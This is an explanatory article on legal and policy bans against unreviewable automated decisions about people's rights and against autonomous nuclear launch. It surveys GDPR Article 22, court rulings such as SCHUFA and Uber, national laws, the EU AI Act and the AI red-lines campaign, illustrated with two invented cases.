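# Bans on unreviewable automated decisions about people's rights and on autonomous nuclear launch

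## Two kinds of decision that some want kept from machines

Some laws, bills and campaigns would forbid people to leave certain decisions to machines, however good the machines are. One such prohibition covers automated decisions about a person's rights that nobody can effectively review. Another covers autonomous nuclear launch, in which a machine initiates the use of nuclear weapons without a human decision on that particular use. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, already restricts decisions based on automated processing alone, and UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 addresses artificial intelligence (AI) in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

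Two invented cases show what supporters of the bans have in mind. In the first, a city pays housing benefit to several thousand tenants, and software compares their declared income with payroll records every month. One month it mistakes another woman's wages for a tenant's because the two share a name and birth date, and it stops the tenant's payment. The letter she receives gives a reference code but no reason. Staff on the telephone line can see that the payment has stopped, but they can't see the records behind the decision or restart the payment, and the city has no appeals office for such cases.

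Elsewhere, a nuclear-armed state has connected its early-warning satellites and radars to software that estimates the probability of an attack. Years earlier, planners set a threshold above which the software sends launch orders straight to the missiles. One night a sensor fault pushes the estimate over the threshold, and the missiles launch before the officers on duty learn of it from their screens.

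### Where the human stands

The tenant was subject to a solely automated decision, which is a decision about a person in which no human exercises real influence on the outcome before it takes effect. It was also a rights decision because it changed her legal position. That term also covers decisions that affect someone to a similar degree, such as the refusal of a loan or a job. The decision was unreviewable because she had no effective way to get it explained, contest it, and reach someone with authority to change it.

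A decision can have some of these properties without the others. When a camera system issues a speeding fine without human involvement, the decision is solely automated and concerns rights, but it is reviewable if the driver can challenge it in court. A music service's choice of the next song is automated but doesn't affect anyone's rights. A committee of officials that refuses visas in secret, with no appeal, makes unreviewable decisions without any machine, so a ban on unreviewable automated decisions would not cover it.

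Much of the software in public offices and companies is decision support. It gathers, ranks or recommends, and a human formally makes the decision. Suppose the city hires an official to confirm each stopped payment, but gives her 400 cases a day and shows her only the software's verdict. Her name would be on every decision, but she would have no real influence on any of them, so under the definition above they would still be solely automated. Her workload would be part of the problem, and so would automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence suggests it is wrong.

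Engineers and military writers describe the human's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they supervise and can stop it, and out of the loop if no one can intervene in time. In the benefit office, an official in the loop would approve each decision to stop a payment, while an official on the loop would watch a list of pending stops and cancel the doubtful ones before payday. With the missiles, a leader in the loop would have to order the launch, while an officer on the loop would have a few minutes to abort one already under way.

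The middle position covers very different amounts of human control. A benefits supervisor with ten days and access to the payroll records can largely make the decision herself, while an officer with four minutes who sees only what the software shows can do little more than watch. Many writers on the subject therefore want more than a human somewhere in the process. They usually call for "meaningful human control", which requires the human to have the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and to answer for it. Philosophers and engineers have competing theories of what that standard involves.

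### Deciding beforehand and reviewing afterwards

People can control a decision either by making it themselves before it takes effect or by reviewing it later and undoing it. Debates about AI often treat both as "human oversight", but the difference is decisive for the two bans.

Later review can repair most of the harm to the tenant. A reviewer can compare the two women's records, restore the payment, pay the arrears and perhaps compensate her for the late fees on her rent, though she will still have gone through some bad weeks. But she first has to learn that there was a decision and what it rested on, and then file a complaint, which someone who is ill or does not read the language well may never do. The reviewer also needs the power to change the result, and has to act before a temporary loss leads to a permanent one such as eviction. A legal system can reduce that last risk by suspending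 the decision until the appeal is over, in which case review protects her nearly as well as a prior human decision would.

Even so, some decisions about people's rights cannot be fully undone. A court can release a wrongly jailed man and compensate him, but it cannot return the months. A refugee sent back to the government she fled may not survive to be compensated. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a discussion in London in December 2025 in which experts singled out decisions of this sort: criminal sanctions, including imprisonment and the death penalty, and the separation of children from their parents. The case for having a human decide beforehand is much stronger for these than for a housing payment.

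No later review can repair the harm from a mistaken nuclear launch. A crew can turn a bomber round, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, and its warheads arrive within about half an hour or less. The state under attack may fire back before anyone has established that the launch was an error. An inquiry could later identify the faulty sensor and the planners who trusted it, which might matter a good deal for assigning blame and designing the next system. People have to exercise any control over a launch before it happens.

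The two kinds of decision differ in how far in advance a human can decide. The definition of autonomous launch requires a human decision on the particular use, so a rule written years earlier for imagined circumstances does not count. This excludes the argument that the planners in the missile case made the decision when they set the threshold and that the software merely carried it out. The standard for rights decisions is less strict. Legislators often write general rules about income limits, and few people object when a computer applies one to an undisputed income. People object when the facts are in dispute or the rule fits the case badly, and the tenant can find nobody to tell.

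### A ban on a use and a safety requirement on a system

A developer can satisfy a safety requirement by building a better system, but a ban on a use applies however accurate the system is. Suppose that the city's clerks wrongly stop 2% of the payments they examine and that the software wrongly stops 0.1%. A safety requirement that capped errors at 0.5% would allow the software, and would rule out the clerks if it applied to them. A ban on unreviewable automated decisions would still forbid the software's decisions if the affected tenants had no way to have them reviewed.

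Anyone who defends the ban therefore needs a reason that holds even if the software is highly accurate, and anyone who attacks it can point to the 950 tenants whom the software would have spared. But the city can keep the software and still comply by opening an appeals office whose staff can see the records and reverse the result. The 950 count against the ban only where real review is impossible or too expensive, for example because nobody can reconstruct why the software reached its decision. Under the ban on autonomous launch, by contrast, no later procedure could make a machine's launch permissible.

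The London discussion contains both kinds of rule. For weapons that select human targets, The Future Society reports support for excluding any AI system that cannot tell combatants from civilians or cannot assess proportionality, the legal test that weighs civilian harm against military advantage. A good enough system would meet that standard. The same passage also includes a demand for explicit human confirmation before any lethal engagement, which would apply however good the system became. The proposal on nuclear launch has no performance condition either.

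Safety requirements are still necessary under a ban. For example, warning systems must be accurate even if autonomous launch is banned. A head of state who personally orders a launch because of a false warning has complied with the ban, but the missiles cannot be recalled any more than if a machine had launched them.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the Athens report

Campaigners usually call prohibitions of this kind "red lines". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments launched at the United Nations in September 2025, defines them as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". A red line on uses restricts what people and organisations may do with a system, while one on behaviours restricts what the system may do, such as copying itself without permission. Both bans examined here concern uses.

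The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the policy institute The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley ran the campaign at its launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). More than 200 prominent people signed at the outset, including ten Nobel laureates, and the number has since passed 300.

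Nuclear command comes first among the campaign's examples of uses to prohibit. The broad wording would bar states from delegating launch authority or other critical command-and-control decisions to AI systems. The organisers say the United States and China have already agreed on the principle. The list includes social scoring and mass surveillance but not automated decisions about individual rights. The organisers also say they endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so the list is evidence of little more than what they expect states to accept.

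Both bans appear in The Future Society's account of the London meeting, generally known as the Athens report because the meeting was part of the seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 16 countries discussed which AI risks nobody should permit. They spoke off the record, and The Future Society grouped the results into seven domains. The military escalation domain includes a proposed international prohibition on any AI system capable of triggering a nuclear launch by itself. This is narrower than the campaign's wording because it leaves out other command decisions, but also wider because it would outlaw the capability even if no state used it.

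The proposals on human rights and justice combine the two forms of control described above. No AI system should decide criminal sanctions or other life-altering legal questions, so a human must decide beforehand. People should also be able to contest any AI-driven decision that materially affects their lives, which requires review afterwards. The participants had welfare eligibility, asylum and sentencing in mind. They foresaw that companies would hinder review by invoking trade secrets to avoid explaining how their systems reach a result. They also foresaw that requiring a prior human decision would be difficult to enforce in the military case, because an inspector could hardly tell whether an officer had thought about a recommendation or merely approved it.

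The report's authority is modest. The Future Society says the proposals drew notable support but not full consensus, and the participants had come to a session on red lines at an event convened by a co-organiser of the campaign. The rights ban also seems harder to adopt internationally than the nuclear one. Human rights and justice is not among the six domains that the campaign's organisers list as having come up at every one of their workshops. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes a related difficulty with red lines on discrimination, since the categories of people whom the law protects vary widely between countries.

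### What governments have done by late 2026

The signatories asked governments for an international agreement on red lines, operational and with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers' own plan would only start work on a treaty by then. In the questions and answers that accompany Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the French version of the appeal, they suggest that either a General Assembly resolution could invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers could launch them.

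As far as the public record shows, progress has fallen short even of that plan. The organisers had hoped states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The summit produced a declaration by 88 countries, including the United States and China, but Capital's *Inteligența artificială, reglementată mai strict* (2026) reports that twelve states at first refused to sign and that agreement came only after the drafters made the guidelines voluntary.

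In September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call for control of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 22 leaders backed the non-binding call at launch, but those of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). On 24 September, the campaign's organisers were still urging governments to open negotiations (AI Safety Connect, 2026, *Statement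 on RSI 2026*).

The timetable has since slipped further. On 21 November, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to continue for two more years, according to the Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Two days later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, that is, by late 2027, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An enforceable agreement by the end of December 2026 looks very unlikely.

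Success on this track would probably not have done much for the two bans either. The September initiatives mostly concern the testing and containment of very capable models, but the software that stopped the tenant's benefit could be a simple matching program, and a launch system could run on a fixed threshold. Separate laws and pledges deal with each use, and anyone who drafts or judges them has to answer three questions. What does the ban cover, given that most systems mix human and machine contributions? Why forbid the use outright when a safety requirement might prevent more errors? And what must the human be able to do, so that merely confirming the machine's output does not satisfy the rule?

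## When a decision counts as made by a machine alone

The reach of any ban on solely automated decisions depends on how courts read "solely". A literal reading lets an office escape the ban by having an employee press a button once the software has finished, while a very loose reading would mean that every official who consults a database breaks the law. Legislators have tried several wordings since 1978, most of which left the courts to decide how much a human must do for the decision to count as the human's own.

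### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The European rule began in France. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a government plan to link official files on citizens through a single identity number, and the outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978. Under its second article, no court ruling that assessed a person's conduct could rest even partly on automated processing that produced a profile of them. Officials and private companies could use such a profile, provided that it was not the sole basis of their decision. French law still contains the stricter rule for judges.

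The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 adopted only the weaker rule. Article 15 required member states to give everyone the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right applied only when software evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work, and the decision had legal effects or significantly affected the person. States had to allow exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Under the contract exception, a firm that gave the applicant what she had asked for needed no safeguards.

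In its 1992 explanatory memorandum, the European Commission's main worry was that decision-makers would give too much weight to a computer's result because it looked objective, and so abdicate their own responsibility. The word "solely" addresses that worry poorly because, read literally, it excludes a decision signed by an official, even one who always defers to the software.

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 kept the word "solely" but dropped the requirement that the software evaluate something personal. It covers automated processing "including profiling". Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The program that stopped the tenant's housing benefit only compared two income figures, so it would have been a doubtful case under the directive, but it easily fits the wording of Article 22.

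### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. (Which effects are serious enough is a separate question, and a contested one.)

Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, as some countries' laws do for tax assessments.

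Under paragraph 3, an organisation that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards. These must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 4 narrows the exceptions for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. Such decisions require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

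None of this defines "solely". The EU's privacy regulators interpreted the word in guidelines that they revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, human oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's profiles without actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The previous section's definition of a solely automated decision follows the same idea.

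The regulators also read "necessary" narrowly in the contract exception, so automation does not qualify if an equally effective and less intrusive method exists. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A lender with a few hundred applications a week would find that harder to argue, because its staff could read them.

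### A prohibition or a right to invoke

For years lawyers disagreed about whether paragraph 1 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. Under a prohibition, an organisation breaks the law by making the decision even if nobody complains, whereas under a right it may automate until someone objects.

The wording favours the second reading, which the legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended in 2021. Paragraph 1 uses the word "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, in a section whose title begins with the right to object. A companion directive on policing, which the EU adopted on the same day, explicitly requires member states to prohibit comparable decisions. If legislators had meant the same thing in the GDPR, they could have used the same word.

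The structure of the article supports reading paragraph 1 as a prohibition. If paragraph 1 only let people object and have a human decide, the contract and consent exceptions would hardly differ from the rule, because paragraph 3 already gives people human intervention in those cases. Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave argued for this reading in 2017, and regulators took the same view in their guidelines.

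The right-to-object reading also has a practical problem, because people can only object to a decision if they know that software made it, and they seldom learn this from a refusal letter. Under that reading, the city would have acted lawfully towards the tenant in the earlier example, who received a reference code, and towards every other tenant who didn't realise that there was something to object to.

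In a December 2023 judgment about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle" and that it can be breached without anyone invoking it individually.

### SCHUFA and the score that is already a decision

SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit agency. It uses statistical methods to calculate how likely a person is to repay a debt, and sells the resulting score to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a person the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

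OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. When the authority declined to act, OQ sued it in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice gave its judgment on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21).

The Court divided Article 22(1) into three conditions. There has to be a decision, it has to rest solely on automated processing, and it has to have legal or similarly significant effects. On the first condition, the Court noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's calculation clearly met the second condition because it was profiling by computer. On the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden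 court's finding that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, and concluded that the score affects the applicant significantly.

The Court treated the calculation of the score as the decision, and no human took part in that calculation. It did not ask whether the bank's refusal was solely automated, which would have required it to examine what the bank's employee did. The employee's role mattered only under the third condition, where the question was how heavily the bank relied on the score.

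The Court explained that the narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. A bank and the agency could split what was in substance an automated refusal so that Article 22 applied to neither. The bank could claim that its clerk had made the decision, and the agency that it had only done preparatory work. An applicant who wanted to know how her score was calculated would get no explanation from the agency, which would not owe her one, or from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores.

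The judgment did not make credit scoring unlawful. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores under the second exception, though it indicated serious doubts. The Court also set no threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses almost everyone below a cut-off clearly draws strongly on the score, but one that also weighs income, savings and an interview may not. The same reasoning could apply to companies that sell rankings of job applicants or tenants, if their customers follow the rankings closely enough.

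### Uber, Ola and the token reviewer

SCHUFA concerned two companies. Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered a simpler arrangement, in which one company both runs the software and employs the reviewer.

Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. The company argued that these decisions were not solely automated because employees in its risk team had examined the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed that finding and described the human contribution as not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not given enough evidence of what its reviewers had done in these cases or of their qualifications for judging them.

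Under the ruling, having a human reviewer was not enough, and Uber had to prove that the review had substance. Who has to prove this probably matters more than the exact definition, because a driver can't see what happens inside Uber's offices. Uber can keep records of what its employees looked at, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the software. A company without such records will struggle to show that its reviewers had any influence.

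On the same day, the court ruled in a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's software gave drivers a fraud-probability score and an earnings profile, which Ola used in allocating rides. The court treated this as automated decision-making too, although the scores only affected which work a driver was offered. The Dutch rulings do not bind courts elsewhere, but the Court of Justice later reached a similar conclusion about credit scores.

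### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation when involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

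The new test is close to how the EU's regulators had already interpreted "solely". The bigger change is that British organisations may now make most solely automated decisions on ordinary legal grounds, provided that they inform people, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. A finding that human involvement was only token can make a decision unlawful in the EU, but in Britain it usually means that the organisation owes the person the safeguards above.

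California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. They define "substantially replace" as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. That is close in meaning to "replace", so the rules may not cover decisions by a person who relies heavily on a score. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

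Under the definition of human involvement, the human must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. This definition is more exact than anything in the British Act or the GDPR, and a company can check its own procedures against it.

An earlier Californian draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by supplying a score that serves as a key factor. That would have covered many lenders like the one in the SCHUFA case. The regulator dropped the wording in 2025 after businesses objected to its breadth. The remaining rules give consumers notice, access to information and a right to opt out, but they don't prohibit automated decisions. A business can often avoid offering the opt-out if it provides an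 appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. California thus chose something like the right to object that the Court of Justice declined to read into Article 22.

### The Digital Omnibus and the wording of Article 22

While courts were widening Article 22, the European Commission proposed to relax it. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would amend the GDPR and several other laws to reduce costs for business. A separate proposal in the same package, which amended the EU's AI Act, became law in the summer of 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates its adoption to 29 June. The proposal that concerns Article 22 is still under negotiation.

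One of the two changes the Commission wanted would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions if one of the three exceptions applies. Logically, this would have forbidden the same decisions as before, since any decision outside the exceptions would have stayed unlawful. But courts normally read exceptions to a right narrowly, and the new wording would have turned these exceptions into conditions for a permission.

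The other change, to the contract exception, mattered more in practice. An organisation could rely on the exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. Under the regulators' strict reading, a lender has to show that it needs automation. Under the Commission's version, the lender would only have to need a decision on creditworthiness before it signs the contract, and could leave that decision to software. Since hardly any lender signs without such a decision, the exception would cover most online lending. Applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

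European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, opposed the Commission's proposed rewriting of Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the article as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and presents the proposal as weakening it. The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, also had doubts. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2026, circulated a first compromise on 20 February (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). It appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, which EDRi welcomed in March in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

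Recital 38 of the presidency's text of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restores the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. But it also keeps the Commission's point that, for contracts, an organisation may use solely automated processing even though a human could also take the decision. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive one.

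A recital can't override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words. "Necessary" is unclear, so a lender could cite this recital against the regulators' narrow reading. The presidency seems to have attached little importance to the point. Its note of 11 June, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the GDPR simplifications that governments had achieved, apparently to answer complaints that there were too few, but doesn't include Article 22.

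In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, objects to the Council's retreat from simplifying the GDPR as a whole and says the omnibus has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. On Article 22, the Commission's version clearly appeals to lenders and insurers because it would let them answer customers within seconds without first having to prove that their own staff could not do the job.

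The governments agreed their position only on 21 October, under the Irish presidency, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the results on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and mentions no change to Article 22. The European Parliament had not settled its position as of 22 October, and negotiations cannot begin until it does, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In March, national leaders had asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely for this one. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 applies in its original form, as the Court of Justice interpreted it.

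### Four hard cases

Suppose a bank buys a score for each loan applicant, and the clerk who signs each approval or refusal refuses 98% of applicants below the cut-off. After SCHUFA, that is strong evidence that the score was already the decision, and the agency that produced it has to comply with Article 22. The refusal rate doesn't show whether the bank's own refusal was also solely automated, because the clerk may have read every file and agreed with the score on the merits. Better evidence would be whether she sees information that the score leaves out, and whether she would have decided differently if the same file had come with a better score. If the file contains only the score and a box for her signature, she has no real influence. She would also fail California's test, because she has no other relevant information to analyse.

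An employer receives 600 applications. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 40 carefully before choosing whom to interview. The software was decision support for those 40 applicants, but the other 560 were rejected without any human considering them. Their rejections were solely automated, even though the recruiter believes she makes all the decisions. That would not be so if she worked through the whole list and the software determined only the order. Whether the ranking amounts to a decision about a particular applicant therefore depends on how far down the list she reads. The employer might still defend the sifting as necessary under the contract exception, but the regulators had in mind tens of thousands of applications, far more than 600.

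An official who approves 300 files an hour in batches has 12 seconds for each. If the files are 20-page disability benefit cases, he cannot consider the relevant data, and his approval is a token gesture, which the regulators' guidelines and the Uber ruling do not count as human involvement. Speed alone doesn't settle the question, because 12 seconds may be enough to check whether the number plate in a photograph matches the one on a parking fine, if that is the only point in doubt. If he opens 15 of the 300 files and approves the rest unread, he has decided only those 15 cases. Reading them can reveal faults in the software, but the software still decided the other 285.

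When a decision takes effect unless an official objects, whether a machine alone made it depends on whether the official examined the case. The benefits supervisor on the loop, for example, can cancel a pending stop to a tenant's benefits. If she examines the file and lets the stop go ahead, she has influenced the decision by choosing not to act. If she never opens the file, the software alone has made the decision, even though she had the same power to cancel it. Two tenants in the same system can therefore have different kinds of decisions, and only a record of which files she opened would show which kind each tenant had.

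Suppose that the city writes to the tenant instead and stops the payment unless she objects. If she objects and an official with authority looks at the case before the payment stops, a human has made the decision. If she is in hospital and hasn't opened the letter, the machine alone has made it. Her silence can't count as human involvement, because she is affected by the decision and has no part in making it. In the EU, the city would need a law that authorises the procedure and contains suitable safeguards. British law would generally allow the procedure as long as the safeguards were in place, but they wouldn't help the tenant until she came home and read the letter.

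## Which decisions affect rights

Software makes many decisions about people without human involvement, and most of them matter little. A ban on solely automated decisions therefore has to specify which ones are serious enough to be covered. Legislators have defined them by their effect on the person, by a list of fields such as credit and employment, or by the kind of judgment they require. These approaches can differ on whether the same decision is covered.

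### By effect on the person

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that has "legal effects" for a person or "similarly significantly affects" them. A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights or obligations, as when an office refuses a benefit or a border authority denies entry. The second part of the test covers decisions that leave the person's legal position unchanged. The GDPR's recitals give the examples of automatic refusal of online credit and automated recruitment, where a rejected applicant usually had no right to the loan or the job.

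The EU's privacy regulators tried to clarify "similarly significant" in their 2018 guidelines. They consider how much a decision alters someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. They also accept that the same act can be trivial for one person and serious for another. They think most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, but repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone already in debt might meet it.

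An effect test can cover harms that no legislator foresaw, such as when an online marketplace closes an account that provides a seller's whole income. But an organisation has to apply the test before it knows much about the people affected. For example, it may not know whether a tenant has enough savings to pay her rent if her benefit payment arrives three days late.

### By a list of fields

Annex III of the EU's 2024 AI Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within each area it lists specific uses. Under essential services, for example, it includes AI that assesses creditworthiness and AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

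The Act normally classes a system intended for a listed use as high-risk, but listing a use does not ban it. Once the relevant provisions apply, the developer of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. A developer can avoid the high-risk classification if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people.

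Annex III also covers only AI systems, which the Act defines by their capacity to infer outputs from inputs. A recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The simple matching program that stopped the tenant's housing benefit therefore probably falls outside Annex III, even though benefits are on the list.

American states usually list fields too. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers "consequential decisions" in seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A decision is consequential if it relates to a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of these domains. Decisions about prices and other terms count if they are likely to limit or effectively deny access. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view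 from DC* that California's privacy regulations cover all of these domains except insurance and government services.

The Colorado act, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. The old law would have required companies to avoid algorithmic discrimination and assess the impact of their systems, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The new one mainly requires disclosure. A company must give notice before it uses the technology and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. The person may then ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, must not default to the software's output, and must have authority to override the decision.

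The act does not stop a company from leaving a decision entirely to software. But involving a human does not exempt the company from the act's duties, which apply whenever the software's output "materially influences" the decision. An October draft of the implementing rules presumed such influence if the decision-maker saw a score and the decision matched it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

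Colorado's act also covers fewer decisions than its list suggests. It treats insurers as already compliant if they are subject to an existing state law on algorithms, and it exempts most health-care providers except as employers. Public benefits are on the list, but the state's Department of Law considers the act not to apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Under that interpretation, a Colorado tenant whose city stopped her benefit would get no explanation or review under the act.

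Even the remaining duties may not be enforceable when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In April, a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's adoption of its final rules in November gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

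The US federal government uses both a list and an effect test for its own agencies. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights or access to housing, credit, employment or government services. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact and give affected people a way to appeal, unless a senior official grants a waiver. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees each decision.

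This kind of combination can exclude trivial decisions in an important field. California requires an inventory of high-risk systems in state agencies, and the definition quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of a 2026 bill is broader. It covers any "legal or similarly significant effect" and gives housing, credit, criminal justice and other fields as examples, so a decision can qualify even if its field isn't listed.

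### By the kind of judgment

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act (a binding official decision in an individual case, such as a permit) entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion if the law leaves it a choice of outcomes, typically by using the word "may". It has a margin of assessment if the law sets an evaluative standard and the courts largely defer to the authority's view of whether someone meets it, as in grading a state examination.

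The section reflects the idea that an official has no judgment to make when a rule allows only one correct result. If everyone who earns less than €1,200 a month is entitled to a payment, a computer can apply the limit as well as a clerk. But if the office may waive a debt in cases of hardship, a person has to consider the debtor's circumstances.

But a rule can be simple when the facts are not. The tenant's benefit depended on a fixed income limit, and the software went wrong because it counted another woman's wages. The same German statute requires authorities that use automatic systems to consider relevant facts that a person raises and the system would miss, though this helps only someone who knows what to raise. (Taxes and social benefits have their own procedural codes, with similar provisions.)

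A decision can also require judgment where the law gives officials no margin of assessment. German trade law lets authorities close a business whose owner is "unreliable". Deciding whether a restaurant owner is unreliable takes judgment, but the authority has no margin of assessment because courts fully review how it applies the word. Section 35a doesn't bind the federal legislature, so a later statute could permit automation even where officials have discretion.

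France's Constitutional Council focused instead on what the software was allowed to do. In June 2018, it reviewed a law that let authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, provided, among other conditions, that they did not decide appeals made to them solely by algorithm. Senators objected that officials would abandon their powers to programs that set their own rules. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the provision because the provision only let software apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance.

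The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain in detail to the person how it was applied to them. It concluded that an authority cannot base an individual administrative decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

The wording on validation allows machine learning. An authority could train a model on past cases, freeze it, and approve each later update itself, so the model would never revise its own rules. The authority would still have to explain the results in detail, and this requirement probably excludes more systems than the ban on self-revision does.

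### What Article 5 of the AI Act forbids outright

An organisation can usually comply with Article 22 by having a human make the decision. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is stricter because it prohibits certain practices even when a human reviews the result. Two of its bans concern judgments about individuals.

One ban covers social scoring, in which an AI system evaluates people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The practice is illegal if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A city would break this rule if it used AI to cut a tenant's housing benefit for returning library books late. The rule generally allows a bank to judge a loan application by the applicant's repayment record, since the record is relevant to the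 loan.

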